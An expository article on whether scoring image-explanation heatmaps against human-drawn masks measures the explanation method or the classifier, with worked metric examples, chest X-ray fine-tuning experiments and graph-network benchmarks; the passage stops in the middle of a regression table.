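# Evaluating post-hoc image explanations against human-drawn masks: does the score measure the explanation method or the classifier?

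## What does it mean to score a heatmap against a human-drawn mask?

An image classifier is a trained neural network that takes a picture and returns a number, called the class score, for each class it can recognise, such as "sheep" or "sofa". A higher score indicates stronger support for that class. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of internal weights until the scores fit a large collection of labelled pictures. This procedure does not produce a reason for any single answer. A radiologist who sees a high cancer score for a mammogram cannot tell from the number whether it depends on the lump in the breast or on something that merely tends to accompany cancer in the training data.

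Post-hoc explanation methods work on a classifier that has already finished training. Given the classifier and an image, such a method computes an attribution map, which gives each pixel a number for how much it counted towards the class score. The map is called a heatmap or saliency map when it is shown in colour over the image. Many such methods exist, and they often disagree about the same image, so researchers need a way to grade them. A popular way is to have a person mark the object or the disease, then compute how well the highlighted pixels match the marked ones.

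A poor match between the heatmap and the mask has two possible causes. The explanation method may have misidentified the pixels the classifier depends on, or the classifier may depend on pixels outside the mask.

### From a class score to a heatmap

Let f be the classifier and x the picture, so that f(x) is the score for the class in question. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) write an explanation as E = g(f, x), where g is the explanation method and E is the attribution map. Most of the difficulty with grading arises because E depends on f as well as on g.

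In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) point out that most explanation methods do not start from a definition of what makes a region important to the network. Researchers check the heatmaps afterwards, either by comparing them with the content of the picture or by altering the highlighted regions and observing how the network's output changes. Six methods appear repeatedly in this literature.

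The plain gradient is the simplest method. It is the rate at which the class score f(x) changes when a pixel's value xᵢ changes slightly, ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Because it measures only the effect of tiny changes, an important pixel can have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture, computes the gradient, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the results to make the explanation more stable. Baniecki and colleagues use 20 noisy copies.

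Integrated Gradients begins with a baseline picture, often a completely black one, and blends it into the real picture in small steps. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The attributions then add up to the difference in class score between the real picture and the baseline. (One side effect: with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero.)

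Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. The total stays at least approximately the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels.

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network, where the picture has become a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the grids up, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the picture. The maps are coarse because they are stretched from such small grids. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to mammograms, and each cell of the map spanned about 6 mm.

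Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. It covers a patch of the image, runs the classifier again and measures how far the class score drops, then repeats this with the patch in other positions. A pixel's attribution is the average drop over all the patches that covered it. The covered images can be unlike anything in the training data, which sometimes gives odd results. When Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) blacked out part of a field in an overhead image in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, the score for agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99.

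Comparing a heatmap with a mask requires one non-negative number per pixel, but gradient-type methods return a value for each colour channel, and many of these values are negative. Jaheen keeps only the positive part. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried ten rules for merging the channels and reported the best-scoring rule for each method. This is fair if everybody does it, but a published score then depends on the merging rule as well as the method.

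### Where the masks come from

A human mask M is the set of pixels that a person marked. Most people who drew masks did so for purposes other than evaluating explanations. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) distinguishes masks in which annotators explicitly highlighted the features they thought relevant from existing annotations, such as object segmentations and bounding boxes, that researchers commonly reuse.

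A segmentation follows the outline of the object. A bounding box is the rectangle around it, so it includes some background at the corners, and a heatmap that highlights the grass next to a sheep's legs may get credit for it. In medicine, the masks are usually radiologists' outlines. The mammography collection that Jaheen used contains 3,568 outlined lesions from 1,566 patients, and CheXlocalize, the chest X-ray collection that Baniecki and colleagues used, has 902 images with outlines for ten labels.

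Drawing conventions affect the score. Some breast lesions are clusters of tiny calcium specks, and the outline encloses the whole cluster, including the ordinary tissue between the specks. A heatmap that marked the specks exactly would fill only a small part of the mask.

A mask can also pool the markings of several annotators. Each pixel's value is then the share of annotators who marked it, and someone has to decide how much agreement is enough. Pooling evens out individual quirks, but the mask still doesn't depend on the classifier. The same is true of any human-drawn mask, because annotators look at the image and aren't asked which pixels a particular network uses.

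### Four scores and a 16-pixel picture

The pointing game uses only the peak of the map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it with a simple rule: if the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object, count a hit, otherwise a miss. The score is

hits ÷ (hits + misses),

which they computed for each object category and then averaged over categories. They also widened the target by 15 pixels on every side, so that coarse maps would not lose out unfairly. Medical papers usually call this score the hit rate; *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), on chest X-rays, defines it in the same way without a margin. A perfect 1 is not a realistic target there. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, report at most 0.575 for Grad-CAM and 0.888 for radiologists, so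 the experts themselves missed about one time in nine.

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two regions, so someone must first turn the map into a region by choosing a threshold τ. Let B be the set of pixels with Eᵢ ≥ τ. Then

IoU = |B ∩ M| ÷ |B ∪ M|,

the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them.

The choice of the threshold τ is a weakness. Practice varies even within weakly supervised localisation, where researchers try to find objects using a classifier trained only on image labels. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) lists one method that sets the threshold at 20% of the map's maximum, another that uses 15%, a third that chose it by grid search, and a fourth whose paper doesn't discuss it. A follow-up, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), warns that a fixed threshold can produce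 an apparent gain with no improvement in the maps, because some methods spread their values more evenly than others. *MedicalPatchNet* handles this by tuning one threshold per disease on a validation set. Tuning makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that human masks help determine the regions that are later scored against human masks.

Arras and colleagues raise a different objection to IoU. It rewards a map for covering the whole object, while a classifier may need only a part of it, say the head of a dog. They therefore proposed two scores that require no threshold and no full coverage. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all attribution that falls inside the mask:

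mass accuracy = (sum of Eᵢ over the pixels in M) ÷ (sum of Eᵢ over all pixels).

Relevance rank accuracy ignores the size of the values and keeps only their order. Let k be the number of pixels in the mask and Tₖ the set of the k pixels with the highest attributions. Then

rank accuracy = |Tₖ ∩ M| ÷ k.

A tiny example shows how far the four can diverge on one map. Take a picture of four by four pixels with these attributions, and let the mask be the four pixels in the middle:

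```
0   0   0   0
0   4   3   5
0   2   0   1
0   0   0   0
```

The mask holds the values 4, 3, 2 and 0. Outside it there is a 5, a 1 and ten zeros.

- Mass accuracy: the attributions inside add up to 9 and all of them to 15, which gives 9/15 = 0.6.
- Rank accuracy: the four highest values are 5, 4, 3 and 2, and three of them lie in the mask, so 3/4.
- Pointing game: the peak is the 5, which lies outside. A miss.
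- IoU at threshold 3: the region B has three pixels (5, 4 and 3), two of them in the mask. The union has five pixels, so 2/5.

Someone could make this map look good by reporting its rank accuracy, or bad by reporting its pointing game result. Changing only the threshold also changes its IoU, from 0 at τ = 5 to 1/5 at τ = 4 and 3/5 at τ = 2.

The scores also differ in how much a single extreme pixel affects them. If the 5 were 50, mass accuracy would fall from 0.6 to 9/60 = 0.15, but rank accuracy would stay at 3/4 because the order would not change.

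### Chance level, large objects and the middle of the picture

Whether 0.6 is a good mass accuracy depends on what a map with no information would score. If every pixel has the same attribution, the share inside the mask equals the mask's share of the picture, here 4/16 = 0.25. A random ordering of the pixels gives the same rank accuracy on average. The map in the example beats this chance level on both scores. With a mask of ten pixels, the chance level would be 10/16 = 0.625, and a mass accuracy of 0.6 would fall below it.

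In the pointing game, a randomly placed peak hits the target with a probability equal to the target's share of the image. A tolerance margin enlarges the target and so raises this chance level. Jaheen counted a peak within 5 mm of the lesion as a hit, so he computed the chance level from the lesion plus that margin.

Real datasets differ enormously in how much of the image the mask covers. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) measured this for ImageNet, the photo collection behind most publicly available classifiers, and found that objects fill about half the picture on average, measured by bounding box. A blank map would therefore get a mass accuracy of roughly 0.5 against such boxes. In Jaheen's mammograms, the median lesion covers 1.3% of the breast, so a mass accuracy of only 0.1 would be nearly eight times chance. In the overhead images that Klotz and colleagues study, a single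 class such as forest may fill the entire frame, in which case any map gets a perfect score.

A raw score therefore means little without the size of the mask. One remedy is to build the chance level into the score. Jaheen divides the average attribution inside the lesion by the average outside it and takes the base-2 logarithm, so a uniform map scores 0 at any lesion size. Mixing in a small amount of a uniform map keeps the result finite. In the 16-pixel example, the averages are 9/4 and 6/12, which gives a ratio of 4.5 and a score of a little over two bits. The correction is incomplete because the highest possible score still rises as the lesion shrinks. Jaheen adjusts for lesion area separately when comparing groups of patients.

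Another problem, which the uniform map does not capture, is that people tend to put the subject in the middle of a photograph. Fatima and colleagues found that most ImageNet objects are near the centre and hardly any are in the corners. *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (2016) reports the same tendency in consumer photos, so it includes a baseline that always peaks at the centre of the picture. In the 16-pixel example, this baseline would score a hit, whereas the actual map scored a miss.

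Zhang and colleagues ran the same baseline on two standard photo collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. They also reported results separately for a difficult subset of each, containing pictures where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one object of another category is present. The table gives pointing-game accuracy in per cent for one of their networks, CNN-S. Contrastive excitation backprop is the method they proposed.

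| Map | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| Plain gradient | 78.6 | 59.8 | 38.7 | 30.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 78.7 | 61.7 | 43.0 | 37.0 |

A dot in the middle of the picture beat LRP on VOC, but that doesn't mean the dot explains the network better. Zhang and colleagues call the game trivial for pictures with a large dominant object, and the dot's score fell from 69.5 to 42.6 on the difficult subset, which supports them. But 42.6 is well above the quarter or less that object size alone would predict, even if the 15-pixel margin accounts for some of the difference. The objects' central position must account for much of the rest. The dot does far worse on COCO, probably because the scenes are more crowded and the targets were segmentations rather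 than the boxes used for VOC.

Stronger methods beat the centre baseline. In a later comparison, *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports results for extremal perturbations, Fong and colleagues' method of searching for the small region that best preserves the class score. This method scored 88.0% on VOC, against 69.6% for the centre, and 77.3% on the difficult subset, against 42.4%. The margin almost doubles without the easy pictures, so reporting only the full set makes good and mediocre methods look more alike than they are.

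Overlap scores need a baseline that covers some area. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) uses a blurred blob in the middle of the image, which yields a centred box at any threshold. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and lesions in medical images also have typical locations. Jaheen cites a finding that a map of those typical locations, the same for every patient, can outscore trained classifiers. A blank map is therefore too weak a baseline for this kind of benchmark.

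### Plausible maps and faithful maps

To say what a map has shown when it beats every baseline, we need to distinguish two qualities. Their usual names come from researchers in language processing, who had the same problem with highlighted words. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For an attribution map, faithfulness is agreement with the pixels the classifier uses, meaning those whose content affects the class score, while plausibility is agreement with what a person expects to see highlighted.

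Scores against human-drawn masks measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, describe plausibility scores as counts of important pixels within a region that a human drew around the object. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often quantify plausibility by resemblance to human highlights, and that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. According to DFKI's catalogue, a comparison with human judgement tests plausibility, and only a mask that follows from how the data were made can test fidelity (another word for faithfulness).

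One example comes from Zhang and colleagues, who list among their failure cases a picture of a sink in which the map highlights the faucet. They say that faucets and sinks usually appear together, so the network's attention wrongly goes to the faucet. The pointing game scores this as a miss. But if the network learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map is correct, and the faucet is what researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what people mean by the class. If the network uses the basin instead, the map is wrong but gets the same score.

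Measurements also show that a heatmap can miss the tumour and still carry information about the classifier. In Jaheen's study, Grad-CAM's peaks hit 58% of the cancers in non-dense breasts and 44% in dense ones. Jaheen also tested faithfulness by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, doing the same to the lowest-ranked pixels, and comparing how far the classifier's score fell. For every explanation method in the study, replacing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the score more in at least 94% of the images. This is a weak test, since it requires only that the ranking be better than useless, but many of the maps that missed the tumour passed it.

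Faithfulness also doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, states that faithfulness is judged against the model as it was learned, regardless of the underlying task. A poor classifier can have a perfectly faithful map, which will probably look wrong to a radiologist.

The dot in the middle of the picture is the opposite case. It takes no input from the classifier, so it can be faithful to one only by luck, yet it agrees with the human boxes on VOC about 70% of the time. Showing that the dot is unfaithful would require knowing which pixels the classifier uses. Nobody knows this for most trained networks, so people have used the human mask as a substitute.

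## Why might the score measure the classifier?

A human mask can stand in for the pixels the classifier uses only if the two sets are roughly the same. Let U be the set of pixels the classifier uses on a particular image and M the mask. The case against reading a mask score as a grade for the explanation method has four steps:

1. The score compares the attribution map E with M.
2. The task of the method is to make E match U.
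3. The score therefore tests the method only where U and M roughly coincide.
4. A classifier can be highly accurate even though U and M do not coincide.

Steps 1 to 3 follow from the definitions, so a defender of mask scores has to dispute step 4. That defence needs what DFKI's catalogue calls the central assumption of this kind of evaluation, that a model that predicts accurately does so for the intended reason. This assumption can be false. Suppose a collection contains only sheep and sofas, and every sheep stands on grass. A classifier that responds only to grass will get every picture right, including the test pictures, because they come from the same collection. Yet U and M have no pixels in common on the sheep pictures.

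### A faithful method that loses

Suppose a classifier uses only the object in a share p of the images and only the background in the rest. A nearly faithful explanation method puts 0.9 of its attribution on the pixels the classifier uses and 0.1 on the others. A second method is independent of the classifier, like the dot in the middle of the picture, and always puts 0.7 of its attribution inside the mask.

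The faithful method gets a mass accuracy of 0.9 when the classifier uses the object and 0.1 when it uses the background. Its average is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

which exceeds 0.7 only when p is above 0.75.

| Share of images where the classifier uses the object (p) | Faithful method | Blind method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
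| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

At p = 0.6 the classifier uses the object more often than not, and the blind method still wins by 0.12.

Making the method more faithful may not help. If a is the share of attribution that it puts on the pixels the classifier uses, the general formula is

mass accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p).

A perfect method has a = 1 and scores exactly p, so it scores lower than the blind one whenever p is below 0.7. At p = 0.5, the score is 0.5 for every value of a, so faithfulness has no effect on it. When p is below 0.5, faithfulness lowers the score. For example, at p = 0.4, a method with a = 0.9 scores 0.42, while a much less faithful one with a = 0.6 scores 0.48.

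Real classifiers usually use both the object and the background in the same image, so the either-or split is a simplification. But if a share p of the evidence lies on the object in every image, a perfect map still has a mass accuracy of p.

The blind method's score of 0.7 is also plausible, since the centre dot scored about that in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC. A perfect method scores p in that game too, so on PASCAL VOC it would beat the dot only if the classifier used the object in more than about 70% of cases. The dot did far worse on MS COCO, so a much lower p would be enough there. The risk of a faithful method losing to a blind one therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

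### Three claims of different strength

The example supports three claims that are easy to run together.

*An absolute score does not measure the method alone.* A mass accuracy of 0.58 could come from a method with a = 0.9 on a classifier with p = 0.6, or from a method with a = 0.58 on a classifier that always uses the object. One score cannot determine both a and p. This claim needs no evidence about real classifiers, and it applies to high scores too. A program that outlined the most prominent object would score close to 1 on any classifier, including one that responds only to grass.

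A ranking of explanation methods on one fixed classifier can be inverted, but only if the classifier mostly uses the background or a competing method favours objects for reasons unrelated to the classifier. How often this happens would have to be measured.

*A difference in score between classifiers is weak evidence about the explanation method.* The same method with a = 0.9 scores 0.82 on a classifier with p = 0.9 and 0.58 on one with p = 0.6, a gap of 0.24. The method may also contribute to such a gap, because it can be more faithful on one network than on another. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that explanation methods that work well on some graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph or whole graphs such as molecules, fail on other architectures of this kind.

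Baniecki and colleagues claim that a mask comparison evaluates the model-explanation pipeline, meaning the classifier and the explanation method as a unit. The arithmetic above is enough to establish this. They also make the stronger claim that the comparison "primarily" evaluates the model. For this to be true, swapping the classifier would have to change the score more than swapping the explanation method does, and only experiments can show whether it does.

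### Does a shared classifier remove the problem?

A defender of mask scores can reply that researchers should compare all methods on the same classifier, so that p is the same for every method.

This works for methods that differ only in how faithful they are. If their faithfulness is a₁ and a₂, their scores differ by

(a₁ − a₂)(2p − 1).

With p = 0.8, methods with a = 0.9 and a = 0.7 score 0.74 and 0.62. The better method still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. The ranking is correct as long as p is above one half, so researchers can use it if they have good reason to believe p is that high.

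The reply fails if methods also differ in how much they favour objects regardless of the classifier, and there is evidence that they do. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues that only two of the examined image methods fully passed. The others produced similar-looking heatmaps whether the network had learned its task or had random weights, though numerical comparisons did not always match how similar the heatmaps looked. Such methods depend only partly on what the classifier has learned, and using the same classifier for every method does not correct for this.

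Research on graph networks provides cases closer to the worked example. The usual benchmark plants a small pattern, called a motif, in a random graph and lets the motif determine the label. The motif plays the role of the mask, so an explanation scores well if it highlights the motif. Chaszczewicz reports that Amara and colleagues found in 2022 that simple baselines almost always beat purpose-built explanation methods on the early benchmarks of this type. One of these baselines was PageRank, which ranks nodes by the links between them and uses no information from the classifier.

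Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, made a dataset in which they could control how strongly each type of motif was associated with a particular type of surrounding graph. They trained one network on clean data and another on biased data. A good explanation of the biased network should reveal its reliance on the surroundings, but PGExplainer, an existing method, produced explanations similar to those for the clean network, still closely matching the motifs. Zhao et al. were promoting a competing method, and they inferred the network's bias from its training data without knowing exactly which parts of the graph it used. Still, their result shows how a benchmark that used the motif as its mask could give a high score to explanations that miss the classifier's bias.

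Another possible fix, which DFKI's catalogue attributes to Fan and colleagues (2022), is to score explanations only where the prediction is both correct and confident. This removes images in which the classifier found nothing useful, but keeps those in which it recognised a sheep by the grass. It may even make the problem worse, since a classifier that relies on grass is probably most confident where there is a lot of it.

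### A handwritten 3 and a hidden bicycle

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) believed that nobody had yet asked how to judge heatmap quality objectively. They warned even then that a heatmap always represents the classifier's view, that it need not match human intuition or focus on the object, and that it is not a segmentation mask. Baniecki and colleagues quote part of this passage at the start of their own paper.

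Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. The useful evidence for choosing 3 over 8 or 9 is the horizontal bar in the middle together with the missing strokes on the left, which would have closed the loops of an 8. A heatmap that covers the whole digit does not explain that choice. The missing strokes are blank paper, so they lie outside any mask of the digit, but a person asked to tell a 3 from an 8 would point to the same gap. A faithful map can therefore score poorly against the mask even when the classifier and the person rely on the same evidence.

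Context creates a similar mismatch. Samek and colleagues note that if something hides a bicycle's wheels and handlebar, the presence of a cyclist may be a good explanation of the classifier's answer. Statistical properties of the whole image can also distinguish classes, so the evidence need not be in any one place. A classifier may even use what statisticians call suppressor variables, which here are pixels that carry no information about the class by themselves but help it interpret other pixels.

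Relying on unexpected pixels is also not always a defect. Baniecki and colleagues point out that people sometimes use machine learning to discover correlations they didn't know about. A classifier that picked up a real sign of disease outside the radiologist's outline would be valuable, but a map that faithfully showed the pixels it relied on would get a poor score.

### Parts and duplicates

Arras and colleagues objected to IoU because a classifier sometimes uses only part of the object. They proposed two replacements, mass accuracy and rank accuracy, but only mass accuracy fully meets this objection. Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels and the classifier uses 20 of them. A perfect map that marks only those 20 has an IoU of 0.2 and a mass accuracy of 1. Its rank accuracy depends on which pixels fill the other 80 places in the top 100, although none of them affects the class score.

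The motif in many graph benchmarks is a "house", a square with a triangle for a roof. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the whole house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so do the smaller square and triangle. The network may not need the full house, so a method that highlights only the roof could be right. The paper proposes searching for the smallest motif that suffices for the specific network and using it as the ground truth. This would make the mask depend on the classifier, as it should. But the search is itself an explanation method, so someone has to check that it is faithful too.

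Redundant evidence is harder to deal with, because it makes U itself ambiguous. Imagine a picture of two sheep, and let the class score be

f = max(s₁, s₂),

where s₁ = 1.0 is the strength of the evidence from one sheep and s₂ = 0.9 from the other. The gradient falls entirely on the stronger sheep. Covering that sheep lowers the score by only 0.1, covering the weaker one changes nothing, and covering both removes the score completely. Whether the classifier "uses" the weaker sheep depends on whether we change the two regions separately or together. Two explanation methods can thus disagree without either having made a mistake.

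When the two sources of evidence are two sheep, the choice between defensible maps has little effect on the score, because both sheep are inside the mask. But if the second source is the grass, which is outside the mask, one defensible map can have a mass accuracy of 1 and another 0.

A partial remedy comes from Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. They collect all the valid explanations for an example in a set ζ, compute the overlap with each, and keep the best:

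accuracy = max over M in ζ of IoU(E, M).

Their example is a collection of molecules, some of which cause mutations, where carbon rings with either of two chemical groups count as valid evidence. For the two sheep, the set would contain an outline of each animal and an outline of both. With such a set, a method does not score lower for choosing one valid explanation over another. But someone has to list every valid explanation in advance, and a person who draws masks of sheep will not add the grass. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may rely on an entirely different rationale, and that comparing its explanation with the listed ones is then incorrect.

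### Accuracy is a different quantity

The mask score depends on where in the image the classifier's evidence lies, whereas accuracy is how often the classifier gives the correct label. It is therefore a mistake to say, as people sometimes do, that mask scores measure the model's accuracy.

A more accurate classifier can get a lower mask score. The sheep-and-sofa classifier is always right and uses only grass, so a map with a = 0.9 gets a mass accuracy of 0.1 on its sheep pictures. A classifier that used only the animal but kept confusing sheep with goats would have poor accuracy, yet the same method would score 0.9. Baniecki and colleagues fine-tuned a single network in different ways and produced classifiers with similar predictive performance but very different mask scores.

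Some of the confusion probably comes from loose wording. Baniecki and colleagues write in their abstract that mask comparison evaluates the "quality" of models, which a reader could easily take to mean accuracy. Elsewhere they specify low localisation performance, meaning that the classifier's evidence lies outside the marked region. Samek and colleagues say that heatmap quality depends on the classifier's performance, and that a random classifier will give random heatmaps. They add that, in their experience, heatmaps become more intuitive as accuracy rises, but that human and classifier explanations may still differ.

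They did find that heatmap quality tended to correlate with accuracy as one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. But they measured heatmap quality without masks. They replaced small squares of the image with random values, starting with the squares the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded how far the class score fell. Their result shows that better-trained networks can have more informative heatmaps by that test, but not whether those heatmaps also agree better with human-drawn masks.

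### When the researchers made the data themselves

Graph researchers have an advantage with synthetic benchmarks, where they know what determines the label because they planted the motif. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that even this is not enough to judge an explanation, since the network may not use the motif. Chaszczewicz lists the pitfalls they identified. The table splits the last pitfall into weak performance and misalignment, and adds an equivalent for images.

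| Pitfall | Graph network | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bias term | The network answers "A" by default and responds only to evidence of B, so motif A plays no part | A cat-or-dog classifier answers "cat" unless it detects a dog, so a faithful map need not highlight the cat |
| Redundant evidence | Part of the motif is enough for the correct answer | The head is enough to recognise the dog |
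| Trivial explanation | A node's nearest neighbours, or PageRank, already match the motif | A dot in the middle already hits the object |
| Weak performance | The network has not learned the task well, so a missed motif may not be the method's fault | A poorly trained classifier responds to overall colour |
| Misalignment | The architecture forces the network to process parts of the graph outside the motif | The network shrinks the picture, and a small lesion merges with the tissue around it |

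Of the five pitfalls, a trivial explanation lets a bad method score well, while the other four mostly lower a good method's score. High classifier accuracy guards against only one of the five, weak classifier performance.

*DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus, Faber and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives a concrete example of the bias term. It describes a graph network that can be converted into decision trees, whose rules a person can read. On a benchmark whose graphs contain either a house or a cycle, the network learned only what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". The benchmark's ground truth for the cycle class is therefore wrong for this network. On a collection of real proteins, the network just counted certain chemical structures and ignored how the amino acids were connected.

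The architecture was unusual, so the result doesn't prove that ordinary graph networks take the same shortcut. But it was about as accurate as an ordinary network, so accuracy alone was not enough to tell the two solutions apart.

Samek's group and Faber's group shared the worry but recommended nearly opposite remedies. Samek and colleagues stopped using masks and altered the input instead. Faber and colleagues objected that if either of two motifs is sufficient, removing one leaves the output unchanged and makes an important motif look irrelevant. Removing parts also produces graphs unlike those in the training data. They preferred to keep the comparison with a ground truth and design the data so that the network has to use the intended evidence. No explanation method did well on all three of their new benchmarks.

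Researchers still use these benchmarks, with further precautions. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) uses the Infection benchmark, in which the network predicts how far a node is from an infected one. The study considers only nodes with a unique path of infection, because a node with two equally short paths would have two correct explanations.

### A label that persists

Despite the warning, some researchers still classify these scores as measures of fidelity. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines fidelity as the extent to which an explanation faithfully reflects the model's behaviour. It lists the pointing game, IoU, mass accuracy and rank accuracy as measures of fidelity, and explains that the first two quantify it through alignment with ground-truth masks. The same list includes deletion tests, which remove highlighted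 pixels and measure the effect on the classifier. DFKI's catalogue would put a comparison with human-drawn masks under plausibility instead.

The survey's choice is partly defensible. Arras and colleagues designed mass and rank accuracy for synthetic images, where the rule that generates the answer also determines the mask. If the classifier follows that rule, the scores measure fidelity. The same formula measures plausibility when applied to a radiologist's outline, so classifying these scores requires knowing where the mask came from.

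Wan and colleagues seem to have followed the stricter view in practice. They compared Grad-CAM and eleven related methods on a collection of bird photographs, which they chose for its detailed annotations of the birds' parts. They measured fidelity by setting the highest-ranked pixels to zero and recording how far the classifier's confidence fell.

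## How much does the score change when only the classifier changes?

In the worked example, one explanation method scored 0.82 on one classifier and 0.58 on another, but those numbers were made up. To measure the effect on real networks, researchers keep the explanation method fixed and change the classifier, either by ordinary retraining or by a stronger intervention, training the classifier on its own heatmaps.

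### One X-ray classifier, tuned two ways

Baniecki and colleagues took the forceful route. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network common in medical imaging, to recognise 14 findings in chest X-rays. They then trained it further on 668 X-rays from CheXlocalize, the collection with radiologists' outlines. This fine-tuning added a penalty for heatmaps that differ from the outline:

L_align = (1/n) Σ ‖E′(x) − M(x)‖²

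Here n is the number of images, and E′ is the attribution map with negative values set to zero and the rest rescaled from 0 to 1. The mask M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. The full objective was the usual classification loss plus α·L_align, with α = 1. For a second version of the network, they replaced M with 1 − M, so the penalty pushed the attribution map out of the diseased region.

On the 16-pixel picture from the first section, the alignment penalty is 2.6 and the misalignment penalty is 11.8. Most of the 11.8 comes from the ten blank pixels outside the mask, because the misalignment penalty is lowest when the whole area outside the mask lights up. The misalignment penalty therefore doesn't reproduce the behavior of a classifier that relies on one small hospital marker.

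The researchers scored the results on 234 other X-rays, of which 80 show atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and 109 show an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest). AUC in the table is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it.

| Finding | Version of the network | AUC | Grad-CAM hit rate |
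|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Tuned towards the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Tuned away from the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Tuned towards the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Tuned away from the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same Grad-CAM procedure, but someone who saw only the hit rates of 0.58 and 0.03 would probably think they came from two explanation methods, one decent and one useless. The AUC doesn't reveal this difference either. For the second finding, it rose equally in both tuned versions, which suggests that the extra training helped regardless of where the heatmap pointed.

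The jump to 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because the mediastinum is in the middle of the chest in every patient. A network could satisfy the penalty by producing a heatmap with a bright centre for every X-ray. For atelectasis, which varies more in position, the tuned network still missed about four times in ten.

### Is the classifier's effect larger than the method's?

This experiment shows that a mask score can change enormously while the explanation method stays the same. Because it includes only one explanation method, it can't establish that such scores "primarily" evaluate the classifier.

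A second experiment had twelve pipelines. Baniecki and colleagues combined three architectures with four methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP. The architectures were DenseNet-201 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, which cut the picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. The researchers tuned every pipeline in both directions, for one disease at a time, and computed

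R = average over images of [D(aligned) − D(misaligned)],

where D is mass accuracy or rank accuracy. They call a pipeline robust if R is near zero, meaning that tuning could not move its score.

The largest shift came from Swin with SmoothGrad, without pre-training on other radiology images. R was 0.174 for mass accuracy and 0.243 for rank accuracy, although the AUCs of the aligned and misaligned versions differed by only 0.001 (0.724 against 0.723). Scores for most pipelines changed much less. The two versions did not always perform equally well, however. Their AUCs differed by more than 0.05 in eight of the 24 combinations, counting each pipeline with and without pre-training. For DenseNet with Integrated Gradients, not pre-trained, the AUCs were 0.759 and 0.605, so the comparison was no longer between equally good classifiers.

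The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the per-image differences. Each coefficient below is the average change in R relative to the baseline, which is DenseNet with plain gradient explanations.

| Change | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: ViT | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| Architecture: Swin | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| Method: Integrated Gradients | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Method: SmoothGrad | 0.038 | 0.052 |
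| Method: LRP | −0.044 | −0.030 |

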